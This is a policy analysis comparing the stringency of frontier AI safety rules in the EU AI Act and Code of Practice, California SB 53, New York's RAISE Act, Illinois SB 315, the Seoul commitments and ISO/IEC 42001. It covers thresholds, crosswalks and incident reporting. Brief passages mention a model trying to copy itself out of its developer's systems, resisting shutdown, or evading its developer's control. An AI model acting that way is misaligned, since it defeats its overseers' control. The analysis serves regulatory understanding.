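# Comparing the Stringency of AI Safety Requirements Across Codes, Laws and Standards

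## The documents being compared and what stringency means

Since 2023, governments, companies and standards bodies have written documents that set safety requirements for developers, meaning the companies that train or supply the most capable AI models. Some of these documents are laws, others are voluntary promises, and one is an international standard against which a company can seek certification. Nearly all call for developers to assess whether their models could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and to write down how they will control that risk. Because the documents overlap so much, people want to know which is the strictest.

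It can be hard to say which of two requirements demands more of a company. For example, in May 2024 a group of AI companies promised not to deploy any model whose risks they could not reduce to a tolerable level, but no regulator is responsible for punishing a company that breaks the promise. A law, by contrast, might carry a real penalty but only require a company to publish its safety plan, whatever the plan contains.

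### The documents and their status in December 2026

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to a summary of frontier AI laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models.

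Article 55 is short and broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) supplies the detail. Thirteen experts led the drafting over eleven months, and more than 1,000 participants contributed (Prović, *From Code to Compliance*, 2025). The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds these developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same four duties. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Act reserves the formal presumption of conformity for companies that follow European harmonised standards. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore slightly overstates the Code's legal effect when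 it writes that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act.

California's SB 53 is the oldest of three similar state laws. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding SB 1047 in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), Laura Caroli's comparison of nine texts, gives a start date one year too late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law applies to companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and it reserves the heavier duties for those with large revenues. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a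 safety framework, a document explaining how the company will assess and reduce severe risks. SB 53 therefore goes further than the imaginary law above, which required only publication.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, having negotiated a rewrite with lawmakers, and signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, gives the full chronology. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article, so a comparison that uses the 2025 text describes a law that will never apply. CSIS notes that earlier drafts included outside evaluation and whistleblower protections, both of which were dropped. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows the structure of California's law, with the same two tiers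 of developer. As of December 2026, it is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Illinois came third with SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen championed and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It too applies to frontier developers and places most duties on the large ones. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies its main novelty as the requirement that a large developer hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. From 1 January 2027, a large developer needs a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. The framework and audit duties start a year later.

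The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, contain the promise described at the start. They date from the AI summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the time, and CSIS counts 20 signatories. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which it would regard a severe risk as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, apply only to the companies that signed, and carry no penalty.

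ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is a management-system standard. It describes how an organisation should run its AI work, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and when to review the arrangements. Two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, published it in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI, including hospitals as well as frontier developers. Adoption is voluntary, though an independent body can certify an organisation that adopts it. The state laws require every framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, but they do not specify which ones.

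The three state laws may not last in their present form. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Three days later Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The Trump administration has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts.

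### Four components of stringency

Stringency is how much a document constrains a developer. It depends on several factors that vary separately, so it helps to judge four of them one at a time.

| Component | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which companies, models and harms fall under the document | The EU's safety duties normally start at a tenth of the training compute that triggers the state laws |
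| Content | What the developer has to do | Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, and California does not |
| Discretion | The range of choices that still count as compliance | A California developer must describe its approach to outside assessors, but may decide to use none |
| Legal force | Whether the obligation binds, who can enforce it and with what penalty | California's Attorney General can seek a fine for breach of SB 53, and nobody can for breach of the Seoul commitments |

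The Seoul commitments are more stringent than SB 53, the California statute, on content but less stringent on legal force. Signatories to the commitments promise not to release a model they have themselves judged dangerous. SB 53 does not forbid such a release. It requires a company to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides on deployment, and to follow that description, but it leaves the decision to the company. However, a large developer that breaks SB 53 risks a civil penalty, whereas a signatory that breaks the Seoul promise risks its reputation. Closer reading of the texts will not resolve the conflict between these two rankings.

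The other two components, discretion and coverage, do not show which document is stricter either. Both documents let companies choose their own risk thresholds, so they leave about equal discretion on that point. On coverage, neither group of companies contains the other. SB 53 applies to any company above its coverage thresholds, including those that have signed no voluntary commitments. The Seoul signatories include smaller firms, such as Cohere, that are unlikely to count as large frontier developers in California.

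The ranking on content holds only for the one promise. SB 53 also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, and the Seoul commitments lack whistleblower protections. CSIS probably places the commitments among the lightest of its nine texts because Caroli records which documents include each measure, and a short document with one far-reaching promise will look light by that method. Someone who cared only about whether a company must ever hold back a model would rank the commitments above SB 53.

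Rankings of the binding laws can also reverse depending on which provisions are compared. The Code covers more kinds of incident than the New York law, so it ranks first on coverage. But it gives companies longer to report most incidents, so a comparison of deadlines alone may well rank the New York law first.

### Process and substantive requirements

A process requirement is a duty to have or follow a procedure, without a stated level of safety to reach. For example, California law requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to update it "as appropriate". A company with a weak framework could meet the review duty by reviewing it every year and concluding each time that no change is appropriate.

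A substantive requirement is a duty to take a stated measure or reach a stated level of safety or security. For example, the Code's rules on theft require each signatory to set a security goal that includes, at a minimum, protecting its models against insiders and against outsiders who are not working for a state. METR points out that "insiders" includes the model itself, in case it tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. The signatory must then adopt security measures adequate to meet the goal. It may choose among technical means, but a company whose defences would stop neither group has not met the requirement, even if its documentation is good.

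The Illinois audit is a process requirement, though its name could suggest a substantive one. Every year, an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety must check whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the required reports. METR observes that the statute does not direct the auditor to assess the safety of a model. A company could therefore pass with a dangerous model, provided it had followed its own procedures in building and releasing it.

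Process requirements can still be strict. A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours is pure process, but it leaves a company very little room. A substantive requirement can also be weak if it sets a level that every company already meets. Some requirements are hard to classify. The Code requires a developer to define tiers of risk in advance and to release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. This looks substantive because it can block a release, but the developer decides what level is acceptable, as CSET notes, and is constrained mainly by having to decide beforehand. The Seoul promise works the same way. How much either one constrains a company depends on the level the company picks, and a comparison that records only whether the duty exists will miss this.

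### Who makes these comparisons

Legislators compare documents to borrow from them. CSIS wrote its report to inform a possible federal law, and readers with that purpose will care most about content, meaning which duties recur across jurisdictions and which were dropped from drafts under pressure from industry. Some legislators go further and try to build the comparison into law. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly (SB 3444) would treat a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol as compliant if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. This proposal makes sense only if the European requirements constrain a company about as much as the Illinois ones would.

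Regulators usually have a narrower comparison to make. All three state laws let officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" it. In California and New York, the official applying this test has to compare one duty closely and can ignore most of both documents.

Companies that work in several jurisdictions first need to know which rules apply to them. They then need to know the strictest version of each duty, so that a single compliance programme can satisfy every regulator. According to CSET, the strictest rule may govern a company's behaviour well outside the jurisdiction that set it, because training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to build a different one for each market.

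How different the documents look also depends on how much detail the reader needs. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, describe the Illinois act as an addition to an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, stresses that the three states use the same core template. Both descriptions are accurate. The definitions and the list of topics for the framework barely differ, but the filing rules, reporting deadlines and audit requirements do differ, and a compliance officer has to deal with all of those differences.

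Critics usually focus on one component of stringency. A California State Assembly (2025) committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" because of its content, since the bill relies on transparency, whereas its vetoed predecessor tried to regulate more directly. CSET regrets how little the Code makes public. A signatory must send its framework to the AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. SB 53 requires publication of the framework itself, subject to redactions, so it is stricter for a critic mainly concerned with public scrutiny. The Code is much stricter if the aim is for a regulator to see the company's detailed justification before a model goes on sale.

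### Stringency, cost and effectiveness

Economists who study environmental rules often measure a rule's strictness by what firms spend to comply with it. For AI safety requirements, this measure would overstate the strictness of some rules and understate that of others. New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a statement that lists its major owners, its offices and three contact persons, and to pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Complying takes staff time and money but has almost no effect on how the company builds its models. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Requiring them to have one therefore added little expense, but it still constrains them, because a company that used to be free to withdraw or ignore its framework now faces a penalty if it does.

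Stringency also differs from effectiveness, which is how much a document actually reduces harm. Effectiveness depends partly on whether companies keep their commitments. Project Midas's Seoul Commitment Tracker, which CSIS cites, grades companies on how well they keep the Seoul commitments, and gave only one of the leading developers, Anthropic, better than a C. A low grade reflects a company's conduct and doesn't make the text of the commitments any less demanding. Effectiveness also depends on enforcement. Prović argues that the Code's success will depend on whether the AI Office can hire enough technical experts and withstand political pressure from the United States.

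A rule can also be strict about the wrong thing. Newsom gave this as one of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, which was more demanding than any of the state laws that followed it. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, more specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Whether or not he was right about smaller models, SB 1047 could have been the most stringent law in the country for the models it covered and still done nothing about a dangerous model it didn't cover.

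## Choosing the texts and mapping their obligations

Two careful people comparing the same laws can disagree even before they judge strictness, because they used different versions, left out different documents or counted duties differently. Six decisions therefore come first: which version of each text to use, whether to include non-binding texts, which texts to read together, how to split them into obligations, how to match those obligations, and how to record missing ones.

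### Fixing the version and the cutoff date

The Future of Privacy Forum has published two charts that compare California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, but they describe very different versions of the New York law. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025), published in October 2025, uses the bill that New York's legislature had passed in June. Gluck's new edition, published in January 2026, uses the text as the governor had renegotiated it.

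| Point of comparison | New York bill of June 2025 | New York text as rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a large developer | A company that has spent over $100 million on computing power for training frontier models | A company with over $500 million in yearly revenue, as in California |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban, as in California |
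| Report when a model is released | Not required | Required, as in California |

California's law did not change between the two charts, and the author and layout stayed the same. A reader who still relies on the first chart will think that New York bans the release of dangerous models.

Revising an old comparison is risky too, because parts of the earlier version can remain. Gluck's January chart gives the two states identical definitions of a reportable incident, but a few lines later it lists an additional New York requirement of "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, a phrase from the June bill. Similarly, CSIS's analysis runs to June 2026 and covers Illinois's SB 315, but one passage discusses a different Illinois bill, H.B. 3506, which is not among its nine frameworks. CSIS also gives Illinois developers 15 days to report most incidents, while METR gives them 72 hours. METR is the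 safer source here because it cites the section of the statute and updated its summary after the governor signed the bill.

Gluck's January chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, also appeared slightly before the law was final. It said the legislature was expected to adopt the agreed changes in January, but the governor did not sign them until late March. It is therefore worth recording each text's version date, whether it has been enacted, and when it takes effect.

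The comparison also needs a cutoff date, after which the compiler ignores new developments. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom proposed giving California emergency power to shut down AI systems, along with baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If the legislature passed all of this, California's law would become much more demanding. A comparison made in December 2026 should mention the proposal but give California no credit for it, because legislators may weaken it, as New York's did with the RAISE Act.

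### Deciding whether soft law counts

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, excludes soft law, which means guidance, voluntary codes, national strategies and other texts that are not legally binding. It argues that people use the word "regulation" for very different things. The British government has described its approach as regulation although it contains no binding requirements, while the EU uses the word for an act backed by fines. Members of the public who confuse the two may trust AI products because they wrongly believe that strict rules protect them. Companies also benefit if people mistake voluntary promises for legal protection.

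The taxonomy classifies only instruments meant to be binding, using eleven metrics. The metrics include whether the law has been adopted, who enforces it, what sanctions are available, and whether it applies before or after harm occurs. The researchers interviewed regulators and independent experts, and kept only metrics that a coder could apply without much personal judgement.

The paper then applies the metrics to five cases: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, China's interim measures on generative AI, Canada's AI and Data Act, and a Brazilian bill. By the time it appeared, only the European and Chinese texts were in force. President Trump had revoked the order, the Canadian bill had stalled, and the Brazilian bill was still being debated in the Chamber of Deputies. The paper acknowledges this and says that the taxonomy should outlast such changes. That is a fair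 defence of a scheme for classifying how laws are designed, but a stalled bill constrains companies no more than a voluntary code does, and arguably less, since some companies follow the code.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) included soft law in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which surveys the rules for general-purpose AI in places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya. The study excludes the United States and China, and therefore SB 53. It is still a useful model for planning a comparison because the researchers explain how they made each decision.

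Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and ignored anything published after that. They looked for four kinds of provision: duties to assess systemic risk, arrangements for evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibitions and the monitoring that goes with them, and duties to report serious incidents.

A document qualified for the study if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions addressed a risk specific to such models. Loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons automatically counted as such risks, because narrow AI systems do not pose them. The researchers checked for these two risks before applying the more general test of relevance. Otherwise they might have discarded a law about AI in general before reaching its one clause on systems that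 resist being shut down. A document that only mentioned general-purpose AI as background did not qualify.

They also excluded court decisions, because these interpret duties rather than create them. They left out defence rules because these are often secret, so a researcher can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. They left out companies' voluntary commitments because companies have no mandate to govern. This last criterion would exclude the Seoul commitments even from a study that includes soft law, so anyone who includes soft law still has to specify which kinds.

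The search produced 101 documents containing 382 relevant provisions. Only 85, or 22 percent, are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law. Only two of those six, Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI, require anything of the company that built the model.

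The number of documents a country has is a poor guide to how strict its requirements are. Britain has 16 documents and 44 provisions, among the highest totals in the study. Twelve of the provisions are binding, but they all come from two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The 22 percent figure counts provisions as binding based on their legal form, but in some countries guidance has more force than its form suggests. Japan has 25 provisions and no binding law, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance note risks losing its licence. The non-binding 78 percent includes both guidance that governments have chosen to keep voluntary and provisions from bills in Brazil,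 Chile, Kenya and Nigeria that may yet become law.

Schwab and colleagues checked whether their rules for including documents had produced their results. Twelve documents, containing 12 percent of the provisions, had qualified only because they defined a type of model such as generative AI. The main patterns remained when the researchers removed these documents. They also concede that they built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to look the most complete.

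Both choices can distort the comparison. Including only binding law would remove 297 of the 382 provisions, including all of Japan's. Among the documents that matter to frontier developers, it would remove the Seoul commitments, ISO/IEC 42001 and, if the rule is applied strictly, the Code. Europe would then be represented only by four broadly worded duties in Article 55. It might look less demanding than California on content, which would be badly wrong for any company that had signed the Code. Including everything makes a government that publishes many strategy documents look strict.

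For most purposes, it is better to include soft law, label every provision with its legal force, and total binding and voluntary provisions separately. A reader who agrees with *Comparing Apples to Oranges* can then filter out the voluntary provisions. Someone interested only in what a court could order a company to do should use binding texts alone.

### Joining texts that work only together

Some texts make sense only when read together. METR treats the AI Act and the Code as one regime, while Schwab and colleagues record them separately, which affects their findings. They count a duty to report incidents as complete only if it names a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Article 55 of the Act is incomplete because it sets no fixed deadline. The Code does set deadlines, but the fines are in the Act. A company that has signed the Code faces all four elements,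 even though neither text contains them all. Meta has not signed, so the Code's deadlines do not apply to it. An entry that combines the two texts should therefore specify which companies it applies to.

South Korea's framework act is harder to interpret on its own. It exempts AI used solely for national defence or security "as prescribed by Presidential Decree", so only the decree shows how far the exemption goes. The decree also sets the computing threshold that determines which models face the heaviest duties.

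The gap between two texts can narrow when each is read with related law, as with whistleblower protection. SB 53 specifies which employees it protects and how their employer must inform them, while the Code only lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture. On those two texts alone, California is well ahead. However, CSIS notes that the AI Act falls under the EU's whistleblowing directive, which is already quite strict, and METR adds that the directive gives enforceable protection to employees whose contracts come under EU law. California's general law also protects all employees in the state who report a breach of any federal or state statute, whether or not they work on risk, according to METR.

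Adding every related text to an entry would eventually mean comparing whole legal systems. A workable limit is to add a second text only when nobody could apply the duty without it, and to list helpful general laws in a separate notes column. Under that limit, the Korean decree becomes part of the Korean entry, and the whistleblowing directive goes in the notes.

Some of the texts to be compared don't exist yet. New York's law lets its regulator write detailed rules, according to Gluck's January chart, so by 2028 a fair comparison may have to include them. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that companies could also meet some duties under all three state laws by following federal standards. If such a standard is issued, a federal document will set out what those duties require of companies that choose this route.

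### Splitting texts into obligations

After choosing the texts, the compiler has to decide what to count. Suppose two laws each require a developer to write a safety plan, follow it and publish it. The first law puts all three duties in one clause and has nine other clauses with one duty each. The second law puts each of the three duties in its own clause and has eight other clauses.

| | Clauses | Obligations |
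|---|---|---|
| First law | 10 | 12 |
| Second law | 11 | 11 |

Counting clauses makes the second law look more demanding. Splitting the combined clause into three reverses the order, although neither law has changed.

Limiting each obligation to one actor, one act and one trigger prevents most of these accidents. If any of the three changes, the compiler starts a new row.

The clause on safety frameworks in SB 53 shows how to apply the rule to acts. It requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. These four verbs probably describe three acts. A useful test is whether a company could break one duty while fully meeting the other. It could easily write a framework and fail to publish it. But it is hard to see how it could comply with a framework it had never implemented, so "implement" and "comply with" belong in one row, as "follow".

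The same clause lists ten topics that the framework must address, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. Treating each topic as a separate writing duty would turn three obligations into twelve. The topics are better listed as details of a single writing duty, because the developer still produces one document. The mapping should still show each topic, since another law's framework may cover different ones.

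What looks like one duty counts as separate obligations if it has different triggers. For example, a California developer must report a critical safety incident, and much faster if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Likewise, the duty to review the framework every year is separate from the duty to republish it within 30 days of a material change.

The easiest part of an obligation to get wrong is the actor, meaning who has to comply. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a frontier model. Gluck's charts assign the whole report to every frontier developer, while METR describes it as a duty of large frontier developers. Part of the report gives basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. The rest summarises risk assessments made under the developer's framework, which only large developers must have. The report therefore probably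 contains two obligations with different actors. A compiler who had to fill in an "actor" column would have gone back to the statute to check.

Schwab and colleagues used a coarser unit. They normally made one record for each section of a document, however many duties it contained, and tagged it with every subject it touched. This is quicker, which suits a study of 101 documents, but their 22 percent is binding law's share of sections, not of obligations. Its share of obligations is higher if binding laws contain more duties per section than guidance does, and lower if they contain fewer. Schwab and colleagues also warn that their counts show where rules are dense, not where they are strong.

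Splitting obligations more finely does not remove that problem. A duty to give the state three contact names takes up one row, as would a ban on releasing dangerous models. Counts of obligations are useful for finding gaps between documents and checking that nothing has been missed, but they should not be used to judge which document is stricter.

### Matching obligations in a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches each obligation in one document to its nearest counterpart in another. To build one, the compiler lists the obligations in the first document, searches all of the second for the closest match to each, and records the section numbers and exact words of both. The compiler then grades each match as full if a company that met the second document's duty would also have done what the first requires, even if the paperwork goes to a different office. The match is partial if the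 company would have done only some of what the first requires, and there is no match if it would have done none.

The mapping then has to be repeated starting from the second document. Here is a short crosswalk of the California and New York laws, based on Gluck's January chart.

| Obligation | Starting from California: does New York match it? | Starting from New York: does California match it? |
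|---|---|---|
| Write, follow and publish a safety framework | Full | Full |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Full | Full |
| Report a critical safety incident | Full, because New York's deadline is at least as short | Partial, because California usually allows longer |
| Protect whistleblowers | None | New York has no such duty to match |
| File a statement of ownership and contacts | California has no such duty to match | None |

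Someone who worked only from California's law would conclude that New York's is the same except that it lacks whistleblower protection. They would miss that New York also requires an ownership statement and faster incident reports. Working only from New York's law would miss the whistleblower gap. Each pair of duties also needs a grade in each direction, because the two duties in the incident row match fully in one direction and only partly in the other.

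Sources disagree even about the first row. METR says that New York requires a more detailed framework than California does. Gluck finds the same list of topics in both laws, with one difference in wording. A developer must say how it "approaches" each topic under California's law and how it "handles" each one under New York's. She thinks "handles" might suggest a slightly greater expectation of action. METR cites no section for its claim and may have been reading a later version. Each row therefore needs the quoted words as well as the grade, so that readers can see what the disagreement is about.

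Many published comparisons use a tick to show that a document contains a measure. Caroli's comparison for CSIS is the broadest of those that deal with frontier developers. It covers six state bills (SB 53, its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, the New York and Illinois measures, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts), the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. Caroli included the proposal because Anthropic had offered it as a model for legislators while the states were debating their bills.

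Caroli found that all nine texts call for a safety framework, publication of that framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures. They differ in whom they cover, how large a model has to be, which risks count and how bad a catastrophe must be. She concludes that the texts agree on how to govern a model but not on what to govern, with the EU covering more models, risks and harms than any American state.

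The finding on scope is solid, but the agreement on the four measures is weaker than it looks. CSIS counts publication as common to all nine, allowing for redacted or summarised versions. But the Code requires even a summary only in some cases, so a signatory could comply without publishing anything, and CSIS would still treat the Code and California as equivalent on this measure.

A tick for "has a safety framework" would hide just as much of the difference between the Code and California's law. According to METR, the Code's framework must explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. California's law requires the thresholds a company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but not a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable. The frameworks also cover different dangers. California's includes crimes that a model commits by itself, such as extortion, while the Code's includes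 harmful manipulation. A graded crosswalk would show only a partial match in both directions.

CSIS's discussion of outside evaluators goes wrong for a similar reason. CSIS describes third-party evaluation of models and then says Illinois has made this compulsory, but the Illinois audit covers only the company's procedures. The Code does call for independent evaluators to examine new models, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already considered safe. A compiler who had recorded whether each text calls for auditing procedures or testing models would not have grouped them together.

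Agreement among the nine texts is also limited as evidence. Only four of them are laws or, like the Code, attached to one. The other five are a vetoed bill, two pending bills, a set of voluntary promises and a company's proposal. CSIS explains that the texts developed together. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, and the same companies lobbied on nearly all of the texts. The overlap therefore shows what one connected group of people could get accepted, and is much weaker evidence that nine sets of legislators independently reached the same view.

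METR's summary goes through the California, Illinois and EU rules topic by topic, with section numbers, and is written partly for employees who might need to report a violation. It doesn't score or rank them, but it describes each duty in a sentence or two, which makes it much more useful for building a crosswalk than a table of ticks. It also shows where the Code has no real American counterpart. For example, the section on model evaluation covers only the Code, which recommends, among other things, that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release.

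In October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), a comparison of the three state laws. Bailey describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and concludes that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That may be right, but because all three laws rely on transparency, testing it would require comparing them with a regime that sets more detailed rules, using evidence about what happened under each.

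### Recording absences

An empty cell in a crosswalk can mean that the compiler searched and found nothing, or that nobody looked. To distinguish the two, Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every type of official source for the jurisdiction, using the same search terms everywhere, and an outside expert had reviewed the results without pointing to anything missing. If the researcher could not finish the search, the entry read "coverage uncertain" until someone resolved it.

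The mapping produced 205 confirmed absences. The most striking are in incident reporting, which has 78 absences and 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of report. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions, but none on reporting incidents. South Africa has no relevant provisions, because the government withdrew the only candidate text, a draft national policy, in April 2026. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, but only five have more than one in each.

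A finding that a provision doesn't exist is less certain than a finding that one does, because anyone can read an existing provision. The team had no strong reader of Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean, so they relied on AI-assisted translation for texts in those languages, and experts settled disagreements. The researchers accept that a better-funded search, or one by native speakers, might overturn some of their negative findings.

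With only a handful of documents, confirming that a requirement is absent is much easier because one person can read them all in full, but the absence still has to be recorded. METR does not discuss New York's law separately because it is so similar to California's. Its overview table lists the two laws' obligations as the same, except that New York requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. California's obligations include whistleblower protections, so a reader would assume that New York's do too, but both CSIS and Gluck found that they do not. METR also presents the ownership statement as a distinctive feature of the Illinois law, although New York requires one too. Both mistakes come from writing "same as" instead of giving each duty its own row, as a crosswalk would.

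The compiler also needs a separate mark for duties that the study was not designed to find. Schwab and colleagues counted a reporting duty only if it applied after serious harm had occurred. A law that made companies report near misses, where a disaster almost happened, would not have counted. Readers therefore can't use the count of absences to work out which countries have no near-miss rule, and would have to search the laws again to find out.

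## Comparing coverage, harm definitions and reporting deadlines

Some rows of a crosswalk contain numbers. For example, the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and New York's usual reporting deadline is a fifth of California's. Each number applies only to companies or events that meet a definition, so differences in the definitions can matter more than differences in the numbers.

### Compute and revenue thresholds

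Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26. CSIS spells out FLOPs, the usual abbreviation for these operations, as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. The thresholds refer to the total number of operations used in training.

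The European threshold is only a starting point, because the AI Office can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk and can exempt a model above it. California has no equivalent power. Its Department of Technology must reassess the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The difference matters for models that are cheap to train but very capable. CSIS gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that purportedly cost only $6 million, although the full cost of developing it was probably much higher. If a model like that turned out to be dangerous, the AI Office could bring it under the European rules on its own, while California would probably have to amend its law.

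California's threshold counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer as well as the original training run, according to the statute's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can apply before the company has released anything.

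These companies are "large" if they and their affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, including the safety framework. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, so CSIS is wrong to treat the revenue test as a condition for any coverage. However, the penalty section of SB 53 mentions only large developers.

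Funding also doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up could raise several billion dollars and train one of the largest models in the world without being required to have a safety framework, because it had not yet sold much. A small laboratory owned by a large technology company would need one, because its parent's revenue counts.

### Why the counts of covered models conflict

CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute notable models used. Epoch estimated that three models used more than the American threshold of 10^26 operations: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, so about eighteen exceeded the European threshold of 10^25. CSIS infers that the American state thresholds would in practice cover only two companies.

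*What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer from the Brookings think tank, gives different figures. It puts the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, so that no existing model meets it, but it also counts five to eight companies as covered by the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Brookings is almost certainly wrong about the models. If the threshold were that far ahead, the largest models would have used about 10^23 or 10^24 operations, and even the AI Act's basic paperwork duties begin only at 10^23. Timing does not explain the conflict, because all three models on Epoch's list came out before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

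The count of companies is inconsistent with the count of models. Brookings seems to treat revenue above $500 million as enough on its own to bring a company under the law, a reading that would include airlines and supermarkets. The statute applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model or started to train one.

Even so, five to eight companies may be closer to the truth than two. Epoch's list, as CSIS describes it, covers notable models on the market, but the law also covers models that a company is still training or using only internally. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it, and a model can be missing because there is too little information for an estimate. The list also omits models released since May 2026. A careful comparison would therefore give three models as a minimum, with the date, and would not assume that Anthropic and Google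 are exempt just because none of their models are on the list.

Schwab and colleagues relied on the same outside estimates when they classed France and Canada as hosting no frontier developer, because the estimates put the largest models of Mistral and Cohere below 10^26 operations. The tenfold gap between the thresholds matters most for companies of this size, which may fall under the European rules but not the American ones. A developer well above 10^26 has to deal with both. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether outsiders can tell which companies they cover.

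### What the harm thresholds leave out

The state laws define a catastrophic risk partly by whether a frontier model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. CSIS's summary omits serious injuries and joins the two thresholds with "and", although either one is enough.

The qualifying conditions narrow the definition of harm more than the numerical thresholds do. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The laws also exclude risks from information publicly available in similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

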